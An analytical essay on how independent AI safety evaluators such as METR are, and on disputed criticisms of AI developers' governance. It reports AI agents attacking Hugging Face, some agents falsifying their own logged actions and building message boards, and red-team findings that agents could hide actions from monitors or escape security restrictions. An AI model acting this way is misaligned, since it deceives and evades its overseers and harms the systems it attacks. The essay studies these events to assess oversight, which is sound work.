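2. Good Ventures pays for most of the AI safety world, including organisations that fund METR.
3. METR therefore cannot afford to harm Anthropic.
4. The same money pays for journalism that frightens people about AI, which increases demand for evaluators.

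The shares are real, but Bass stated their value too confidently. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* traces the figure to Forbes, which reported that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had moved their stake into an unnamed nonprofit in early 2025. Forbes later put the stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic. At the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that is about $7.7 billion, so Bass treated the upper limit as the actual value. Moskovitz says all the shares are in "our foundation". The latest available tax filing for Good Ventures shows $10.1 billion in assets, but it lumps private investments together and doesn't name Anthropic. If that filing predates the rise in value and the other assets have held steady, even $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares would be a little over 40% of the total, not a majority.

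The evidence that this money reaches METR is much weaker. METR's list of supporters includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute, but not Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, also wrote that the Anthropic shares had not gone to his organisation, which is legally separate from Good Ventures. Some of Moskovitz's money could still reach METR, because the list ends with "many others" and includes funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden that pool money from several donors.

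METR discloses on its website that it has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, is an Anthropic shareholder and was an early investor in the company. That is a conflict of interest, though METR has enough other donors to survive without him.

Even if Good Ventures did support METR, the next step in Bass's argument would be doubtful. Suppose the foundation has the $10.1 billion in its filing plus $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares, and a METR report halves Anthropic's value. The foundation would still have about $14 billion, roughly a thousand times what METR received in contributions in 2024. It could afford to keep supporting METR, so the risk is that it would take offense and choose to stop. METR can take that risk more easily than before. According to CNBC, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to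 August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

The best-documented payments in Bass's chain went to journalism, not to METR. Coefficient Giving's records show two grants worth $3.7 million to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient provided most of its funding as of 2025, and says donors have no control over its reporting. One set of donors therefore has an outsized role in funding AI journalism, but this doesn't show that Anthropic pays METR.

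METR replies that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations made by employees of leading developers or at their direction. Its rules used to be looser. In a fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said it was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Critics would have had good reason to object to that policy, and METR has since conceded the point.

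METR accepts free use of the companies' models, in amounts it calls "significant". Barnes herself named this as a conflicting incentive. METR's researchers need the access every day, including for work unrelated to the company providing it. Wijk and colleagues estimated that the researchers used about $400,000 worth during six days of investigating the Hugging Face attack. A developer that disliked a report could end the arrangement without breaking any promise. METR could reduce that risk by paying for the models with its donors' money.

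Outsiders also can't fully check METR's finances. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy with six levels of secrecy, which covers funding and relationships with developers as well as technical secrets. There are ordinary reasons for this, such as some donors wanting privacy, but an organisation that asks developers for openness would do well to publish every large gift.

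### METR's people

The charge about METR's staff is better founded than the charge about its money, but the best-known version of the staff charge relies on weak evidence. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) concluded that METR has "globalist roots". It reported that the New York Post had cited METR's origins in a centre led by Paul Christiano, Amodei's former housemate and OpenAI colleague. The Post also found that Barnes had close ties to effective altruism as a student, and that METR's chief scientist and several colleagues came from the University of Oxford, an alleged hub of the movement.

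An Oxford education is almost no evidence of a tie to the movement, because thousands of people study there and never join it. Christiano's friendship with Amodei matters more because Christiano shaped METR in its early years, but METR has been separate from his centre since 2023.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", a statement quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). METR also works from a shared research centre, Constellation, where some of those employees have desks. Gyges appreciated METR's candour, but disclosing the ties doesn't remove them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people at a client would usually have a conflict under auditing rules, and suspects that METR would have to withdraw from judging Anthropic if those rules applied to it.

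These ties extend beyond Anthropic. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) records that METR hired a senior economist from OpenAI and Josh Engels from Google DeepMind. Barnes explained that METR has to compete with leading developers for the people it needs. An evaluator without such people would miss a great deal, but those who come from developers have former colleagues at the companies they examine, and some may want to work there again.

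METR's staff also tend to believe that humanity could lose control of AI systems. METR's website says so, and in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, described the attack as a major warning shot that might be the last. Fear of AI would tend to make an evaluator harsher, but it won't reliably cancel out the leniency that friendship with a developer's staff would tend to produce. For example, an evaluator who thinks Anthropic is the most careful company in a dangerous race may be more forgiving towards it than towards OpenAI.

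METR has done similar exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to its list of publications, in March 2026 it reported on three weeks spent attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, in which it found several new vulnerabilities. Its report on OpenAI's monitoring in October also described three weeks of work and a number of new vulnerabilities. METR's willingness to report vulnerabilities at Anthropic is some evidence that it wasn't protecting the company, but two exercises are too few to rule out favouritism.

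### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI faced its largest test of outside scrutiny after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, took no payment. They were unusually open in their report about who controlled what, so readers can judge their access separately from their freedom to publish.

OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. It agreed to seven questions covering 26 June to 13 July, mostly about what the agents did and why. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such cases, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. The inquiry also did not cover the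 message boards that agents had built in May or their attacks on more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

Because of this, the report couldn't examine the critics' main question, which was why OpenAI missed so many signs. It provides almost no evidence about the managers, though its evidence about the agents is good.

Within those limits, access improved as the work went on. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators asked how OpenAI had chosen the records and pointed out the gaps. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them records from about 1,300 agents, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. To check whether this larger set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked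 in the set for the agents that had written them. They concluded that it covered well over 95% of the relevant message board activity, although many individual records had small gaps. Evaluators who can't enter a company's systems can still use tests like this to detect when it withholds a large part of the evidence.

The outside evaluators could not run the research model responsible for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down after the attack and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running every model involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour. OpenAI's decision may have been sensible for security, but it made such an investigation impossible.

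The investigators also depended on an OpenAI product for most of the reading, since many of the records ran to millions of words. They used assistants built on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the attackers. These assistants made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and once described a plainly deceptive act as fairly innocent. The investigators caught no lies but admitted they might have missed some. They could have reduced the problem by having another company's model repeat some of the work, if OpenAI had been willing to let a competitor's system read its records.

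OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without saying so. They stated that it had not, so readers know roughly what is missing.

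METR depends on good relations with companies, and the investigators disclosed in a footnote that they worried a harsh report would discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" about drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its emphasis and tone.

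A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* went too far in arguing that a report edited on these terms "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". OpenAI didn't stop the investigators from publishing that hundreds of agents had joined the attack, or that about 7% of the agents in their records had falsified some of their own logged actions. But the commenter was right that OpenAI could refuse access next time, and the footnote shows that the investigators had this in mind. The report's counts and quotations are therefore more trustworthy than its tone.

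### Three weeks with OpenAI's monitors

A separate pilot began at OpenAI on 21 July, the day the company disclosed its part in the attack, and ran until 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to attack the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. According to a Reuters story published by CNA, the two organisations said they had "a deep level of access". They could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany the researchers on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

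METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Another might have let agents built on Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, escape security restrictions and act with all the permissions of the employee using them. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes. Their findings describe the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding the system during the exercise.

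OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed this time, but said they expected more transparency in future. The pilot gave evaluators better access than the Hugging Face investigation did, since they could read internal code, but less freedom to publish, a difference that a single score for independence would hide.

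AI developers have had varying control over what METR publishes. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote the text, and the participating companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the whole post, which METR disclosed at the top. That is a surprising power to give a communications department, whose job is to protect the company's reputation.

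### What Altman promised and what OpenAI signed

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators should check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. Earlier that month, Anthropic had announced an eight-week agreement with METR to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access too.

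On 16 November OpenAI signed its first agreements, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz and Mother Jones describe the main terms, which the table lists alongside the summer's two exercises.

| Arrangement | Access | Staff the evaluators can speak to | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation (METR and Redwood) | Six days; records of about 1,300 agents and their main message board; not the main model | Nine researchers, at the investigators' request | OpenAI could cut non-public details; the investigators could say whether anything important was missing |
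| Summer pilot (METR and Redwood) | Three weeks; internal code and documents on OpenAI's devices | Some technical staff | Public summary only; the evaluators could not independently disclose cuts |
| METR, November | One large training run: saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and of monitoring | Limited by OpenAI | OpenAI's summary of the agreement gives no terms |
| Apollo Research, November | Four months for a team of six; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Chosen by OpenAI, though Apollo can ask for others | Two public reports; OpenAI can ask to cut confidential details but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
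| Transluce, November | Six weeks; selected models and OpenAI's own alignment tests | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Nothing public about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, November | The inner workings of models, studied with Goodfire's own tools | Limited by OpenAI | Some findings public; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

These terms give evaluators much less access than an employee has. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and their engagements are short. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first job on Amodei's list. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment was narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure close to what an employee studying the same questions would have. Mikita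 Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn, recalls watching outside auditors haggle for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why the auditors had to do this, given Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer.

Apollo's agreement has the most carefully designed rules on publication. If OpenAI removes evidence, Apollo can explain how the gap affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which discourages OpenAI from staying silent. The weak point is that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo talks to, and an employee who fears for their job may not tell an approved visitor much.

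Goodfire studies what happens inside a model, and its main purpose at OpenAI is to help monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks like contract work. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that mainly advises the developer's researchers shouldn't count as a check on them.

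Mother Jones objects that OpenAI approves the members of many of the outside teams, picks the staff they talk to, and sets different terms for each organisation. It argues that a truly independent inquiry would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of what the evaluators investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, a conflict of interest the magazine disclosed, but the terms are public and OpenAI doesn't deny them. OpenAI replies that it had to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that this kind of work has no agreed standards yet. Developers also worry that an evaluator could carry secrets to a rival, a fair worry when the same few evaluators work for several developers.

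Mowshowitz is glad that the agreements exist, because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and most of the partners are credible. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who has little reason to favor OpenAI after its subpoena, also thinks they are a reasonable first step. Experience from the summer supports their view. Two researchers working with escorts and borrowed laptops found serious gaps in OpenAI's monitoring that they would not have found without access, and OpenAI says it fixed them.

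But limited access is much better at exposing problems than at ruling them out. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance that a monitoring system has a serious flaw. An evaluator with full access would find such a flaw 90% of the time, and one with limited access 40% of the time. Neither would report a flaw that didn't exist, so any flaw they report is real. If the evaluator finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 30% to about 4% with full access, but only to about 20% with limited access. OpenAI would be misleading people if it presented a clean report from these pilots as proof that its models are safe, and the evaluators should say so in the report.

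### Repairing the weak parts

Most proposals would fix only one or two parts of independence, and funding is the easiest to fix. Anthropic, while paying Accenture directly, said that in the long term the funding should come from "pooled or government sources". If every developer had to pay into a common fund, no single company could punish an evaluator by withholding a fee. But the fund would not change the friendships of METR's staff or OpenAI's control over what they could see.

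Some evaluators think payment itself is less of a problem. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be "fairly compensated" and that the field should learn from larger, established industries. Epoch AI's *Support us* discloses that the research group receives money from AI companies including Google, although most of its funding comes from grants and donations. Fees could let the field grow faster than donations would. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might ask "Is my business going to dry up?" after an unfavourable report.

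Assigning evaluators at random would help keep them independent, because a company could no longer shop around for a lenient one. Economists have tested random assignment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there used to choose and pay their own auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and three colleagues published in 2013, some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid those auditors, and inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved alone. It would also be harder to repeat in AI, where only a handful of organisations can do the work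 and nobody can recheck a judgement about a model's intentions with a measuring device.

Outside evaluators currently need the developer's permission to get access and to publish, and government accreditation could change that. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that the comparison fails because a bank can't send its supervisors away, whereas Anthropic can revoke METR's access whenever it likes. A law could remove that difference by giving evaluators a right to inspect and a duty to report.

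Fathom, a policy nonprofit, wants governments to license "independent verification organisations" that would test whether developers meet safety criteria. It helped draft the language of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes the idea and that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed two California laws, one creating a framework for such organisations and the other a state register of AI auditors. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, warns that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on developers for income might "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence alone won't prevent that if developers can still choose among the licensed firms and pay them directly.

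Access also depends on common standards. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026 to work on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI's founding paper, with 47 co-authors, defined four levels of assurance and argued that credible audits need deep access. If evaluators labelled their reports with these levels, readers could tell a brief look from a thorough audit. Google DeepMind researchers have described a testing method that may also help, because it hides the evaluator's questions from Google, so the company couldn't prepare a model for them.

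None of this would change who the evaluators are. To do that, developers or governments would need to choose evaluators with different outlooks, perhaps one from METR's circle and one from researchers who study discrimination or ordinary software failures. These evaluators would look for different things, and their agreement would be stronger evidence than agreement between two people who share an office. The drawback is that they might disagree about what counts as serious, and a developer could quote whichever report it preferred.

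Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies whose books they check choose and pay them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, and several of Enron's own financial staff had come from Andersen. Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also required them to replace the partner in charge every five years and stopped members of an audit team from moving straight into a client's top financial jobs. The act created a public board to inspect auditors, but companies still pay for their own audits.

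Lawmakers have found it hard to stop companies from choosing their own examiners. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many investments that later failed. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a plan under which a public board would assign the agencies. The final law left the matter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which never set up such a system.

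AI evaluators could adopt one practice from accounting without waiting for a law. An auditor who can't obtain enough evidence must say so in the formal opinion, or decline to give an opinion if the gap is large enough. Investors treat that as a warning about the company. METR's statements about redactions serve part of this purpose, but the terms of the summer pilot prevented METR from making such a statement.

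## How disputed criticisms turned out

A critic's past accusations show how often the critic has been wrong, while funding, friendships and beliefs can only suggest how the critic might go wrong. That is why Goldman valued a track record so highly. But a track record is easy to misrepresent by choosing which cases to include. If a watchdog has made 20 accusations and half were right, a supporter can accurately list six correct ones and an opponent can accurately list six mistakes.

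This section covers only criticisms of a developer's governance that someone publicly disputed at the time, and on which documents, rulings or admissions later appeared. This rule excludes the warning that AI may cause human extinction, because nothing could have settled it yet. The rule also tends to exclude false accusations, because a leaked contract can prove that a company threatened its staff, but hardly any document could prove that it never did. True accusations are excluded too if the evidence never leaves the company.

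### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In the autumn of 2023 six people sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board. Three worked at the company: Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley had been a trustee of a leading effective altruism charity.

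That October, Toner and two colleagues published a paper on how governments and companies can prove they mean what they say, partly through costly signals. It praised Anthropic for holding back its first chatbot and criticised the rush ChatGPT had set off. Local News Matters (2026), which covered the trial of Musk's lawsuit, reports that the paper also mentioned complaints about how easily users could get round OpenAI's safety rules. Altman asked to speak to Toner about it while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI.

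Sutskever, like Altman, disliked the paper. Musk's and OpenAI's lawyers questioned him under oath in October 2025, and *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces much of his testimony. He thought publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported asking Toner to leave.

But Sutskever had wanted Altman gone long before the paper. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". After he talked to the independent directors, one of them, probably D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo, in which he began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it to the three independent directors by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman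 would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he testified at trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, which suggests more planning than his deposition did.

The board dismissed Altman in a video call on Friday 17 November. It said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that this had hindered their work, according to Fortune (2023). Brockman resigned in protest. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. McCauley later testified that she and other directors had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). By the following Tuesday the board had agreed to take Altman back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their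 seats.

### Whether it was a takeover

Many people in Silicon Valley blamed ideology. The investor Vinod Khosla, whose firm had put money into OpenAI, wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back the benefits of AI. The technology journalist Kara Swisher thought the directors were simply incompetent. Marcus quotes her phrase "a clod of a board" in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board* and says she saw no legitimate reason for the directors to doubt Altman's candour.

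OpenAI's lawyer returned to the first theory in Sutskever's deposition, asking him to confirm Toner's links, through Open Philanthropy and Holden Karnofsky, to the Amodeis at Anthropic. Her questions, like The Stanford Review's later list of connections, showed only which people knew each other.

Events after the dismissal give the theory more support. Sutskever testified that the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic that weekend, with Anthropic's leaders taking charge. He remembered a call on which Dario and Daniela Amodei were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, and he recalled the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. When the transcript came out, Toner wrote that she had not made the call happen and that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' views, according to Marketing AI Institute.

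Even if Sutskever remembers the merger talks correctly, they began after the board had dismissed Altman, when it badly needed someone to run the company. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other. He had pushed for Altman's removal longer than anyone, and he did not want the merger. The talks are therefore weak evidence of why the board acted, though they suggest that some directors would have accepted a result that suited a competitor.

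Sutskever also recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Toner answered, in effect, that this could be consistent with the company's mission. The nonprofit existed to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and a director who would never put that mission above the company's survival would have been a poor guardian of it. That is a reason to doubt opponents who treat the remark as proof of fanaticism. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he was certain that this was not such a case. The remark was also a reckless thing to say to people who were about to lose their jobs.

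Some people who feared AI thought the board had dismissed Altman because it had seen something dangerous. A few days after the dismissal, Reuters reported that researchers had warned the directors about a discovery called Q*, and "What did Ilya see?" became a running question online. Later accounts have counted against this theory. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reported in December that Toner herself attributed the dismissal to trust, not AI safety. Sutskever testified that his memo was about how Altman managed people.

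### What the directors got right

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's firing. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, but OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. According to the summary, the firing followed a loss of trust between the previous board and Altman, and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

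Both sides could quote WilmerHale's findings. The firm concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and its reasons. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024), Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith. That counts against a disguised takeover, but it doesn't establish that Altman had misled anyone, because the directors could have been honest about their reasons and still mistaken. Without the full report, outsiders cannot tell what the lawyers thought of particular incidents.

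Toner gave her first detailed account in May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and in some cases lied outright. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, led with her most memorable example: the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* examined each of her claims and found that Altman seemed to accept the one about ChatGPT. He explained that ChatGPT had been a low-key research preview, built on a model that had been available for months. Nobody at OpenAI expected it to become famous, so not mentioning it to the board may have been an ordinary oversight.

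Toner also said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. A regulatory filing that spring had confirmed that he was the fund's legal owner until he gave up control of it. OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund.

Her most serious example concerned safety. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* quotes her saying that Altman several times gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could hardly know whether the processes worked. This is consistent with the WilmerHale summary, because directors who did not fear any particular product could still worry that they were unable to oversee OpenAI's products. Taylor and another new director, Larry Summers, replied in *The Economist* that they rejected her account and had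 found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. But their contact with him began after the period she was describing, and by then he had strong reason to be careful with his board.

In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published an investigation based partly on memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes its description of them as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The trial began later that month, and former colleagues repeated much of this under oath:

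- Mira Murati, formerly the chief technology officer, said Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).
- McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them.
- Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, with no single cause for the dismissal.
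- Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, said several incidents had made her worry about his candour. The one she described most fully was a proposed energy deal with Helion, a fusion company in which he and Brockman had invested. But both men had disclosed their interest and stayed out of the vote, so it is a better example of a strange decision than of concealment.

Altman denied it all. He told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’ in trial*).

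Several of these witnesses had reasons to be hostile. Zilis has four children with Musk, and Murati and Sutskever have both founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever also had reasons to protect OpenAI, since he still held a financial interest in it and believed it was probably paying his legal fees. The witnesses were less independent than their number suggests. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, so the memo and her testimony amount to little more than one source. Toner and McCauley add more, because they could describe what Altman had told the board.

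The memo's second-hand claims were its weakest part. Sutskever wrote that Altman had been pushed out of his previous job, running the startup investor Y Combinator, because of similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he never asked that executive about it. He also wrote that Brockman had essentially been fired from the payments company Stripe, and said it didn't occur to him to check this with Brockman.

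The best-known safety allegation has the same problem. Toner testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without a review by the Deployment Safety Board, a body it shared with Microsoft, and that Altman had told the directors no review was needed. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of misreporting a colleague's opinion on the matter. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted he did not know whether the model had been reviewed or whether Altman had opposed a review. He said he had learned no facts that changed his view, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Toner's claim about an earlier episode is better supported. She said Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval, which is consistent with what Daniel Kokotajlo reported in 2024.

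The trial in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI left the allegations of manipulation and a toxic culture largely unresolved, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. The court had to decide whether Altman and Brockman's dealings with Musk had created a charitable trust and whether the two men had violated it (Fortune, 2026). The jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman*.

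### How the directors handled it

The directors' factual claims hold up better than almost anything they did in response to them. WilmerHale found that they acted on a shortened timetable without a full inquiry, advance notice to important partners, or a chance for Altman to respond. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo named colleagues the directors might want to talk to, but he knew of no one who had talked to them. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Days later he signed a letter asking for Altman's return, because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed.

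The directors had some excuse for secrecy. If Altman really did mislead people, warning him would have given him time to turn directors and staff against one another, and Sutskever had waited a year for a majority that would listen. But that would justify a confidential investigation, and they hardly investigated. It is also a poor excuse for saying so little afterwards. Staff who heard only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" could not tell whether the directors had good evidence, and many believed Altman.

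The legitimacy of Altman's dismissal is easier to judge. OpenAI's structure gave the board the power to dismiss its chief executive, and WilmerHale agreed that the board had acted within that power. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit board may properly discharge a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour for his opinions, but this one is uncontroversial. It is wrong to call the dismissal a coup, because Altman answered to the board.

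The directors' mistakes harmed their own cause. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the people who replaced them lacked "the same kind of safety experience". The affair was a fiasco, but that is a poor reason to disbelieve what Toner and McCauley say they saw.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, or if they signed it and broke it. The promise also forbade them to mention that it existed. Kokotajlo was one of the few who had refused to sign.

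OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not do so. Altman wrote the next day that the clause should never have been in the company's documents, that he was embarrassed, and that he had not known about it. Piper then published further documents showing that Altman had signed the founding papers of the company that held employees' shares, and that those papers gave OpenAI broad powers to take the shares back. Other senior executives had signed letters to departing employees that spelled out the threat. Within days OpenAI told former employees it was releasing them from the promise.

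The critics were right about the main point. They never showed that OpenAI had carried out the threat, and Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read every clause. But the threat could silence people without being carried out, and outsiders heard about it so late because of the secrecy. Anyone who had judged OpenAI in 2023 by how rarely former employees complained would have been misled.

### The Midas Project and SB 53

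California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as having a "high" level of hacking ability. Within a week, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the new law. OpenAI had released the model without safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required these safeguards once a model reached the "high" level.

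OpenAI did not deny leaving those safeguards out. It said the framework required them only for models that combined high hacking ability with the ability to work on their own for long periods, and that its tests suggested this model lacked the second ability. It also said it was confident that it had complied with the law. But it acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it. It had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitutes.

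The allegation barely meets the rule for inclusion, because only the admission about the wording has emerged. Anyone can compare the framework with OpenAI's explanation. Nathan Calvin of Encode did so and found the framework unambiguous. He and The Midas Project's founder had received subpoenas from OpenAI a few months earlier, which might have made them read it less charitably. The state attorney general enforces the law, which carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and his office would not say whether it was investigating. Without a ruling, the allegation rests on a plausible reading of a badly worded commitment.

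### Promises to pause

Toner and McCauley concluded from their time at OpenAI that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", as they wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024. That was partly a forecast. Anthropic looked like the best counterexample because it had promised, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough.

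On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and removed that promise. The new version says the company would delay development only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the danger was serious. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that governments had not passed the rules it had once hoped for, that tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and that no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. In place of the promise, it said it would publish a roadmap for its safety work and regular reports on risk.

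The reasons are coherent, and some safety advocates accept them. But a sceptic would have predicted them in 2023, since competitors were always likely to carry on. The original promise was also weaker than many people remembered. By late 2024 the policy already said that Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection.

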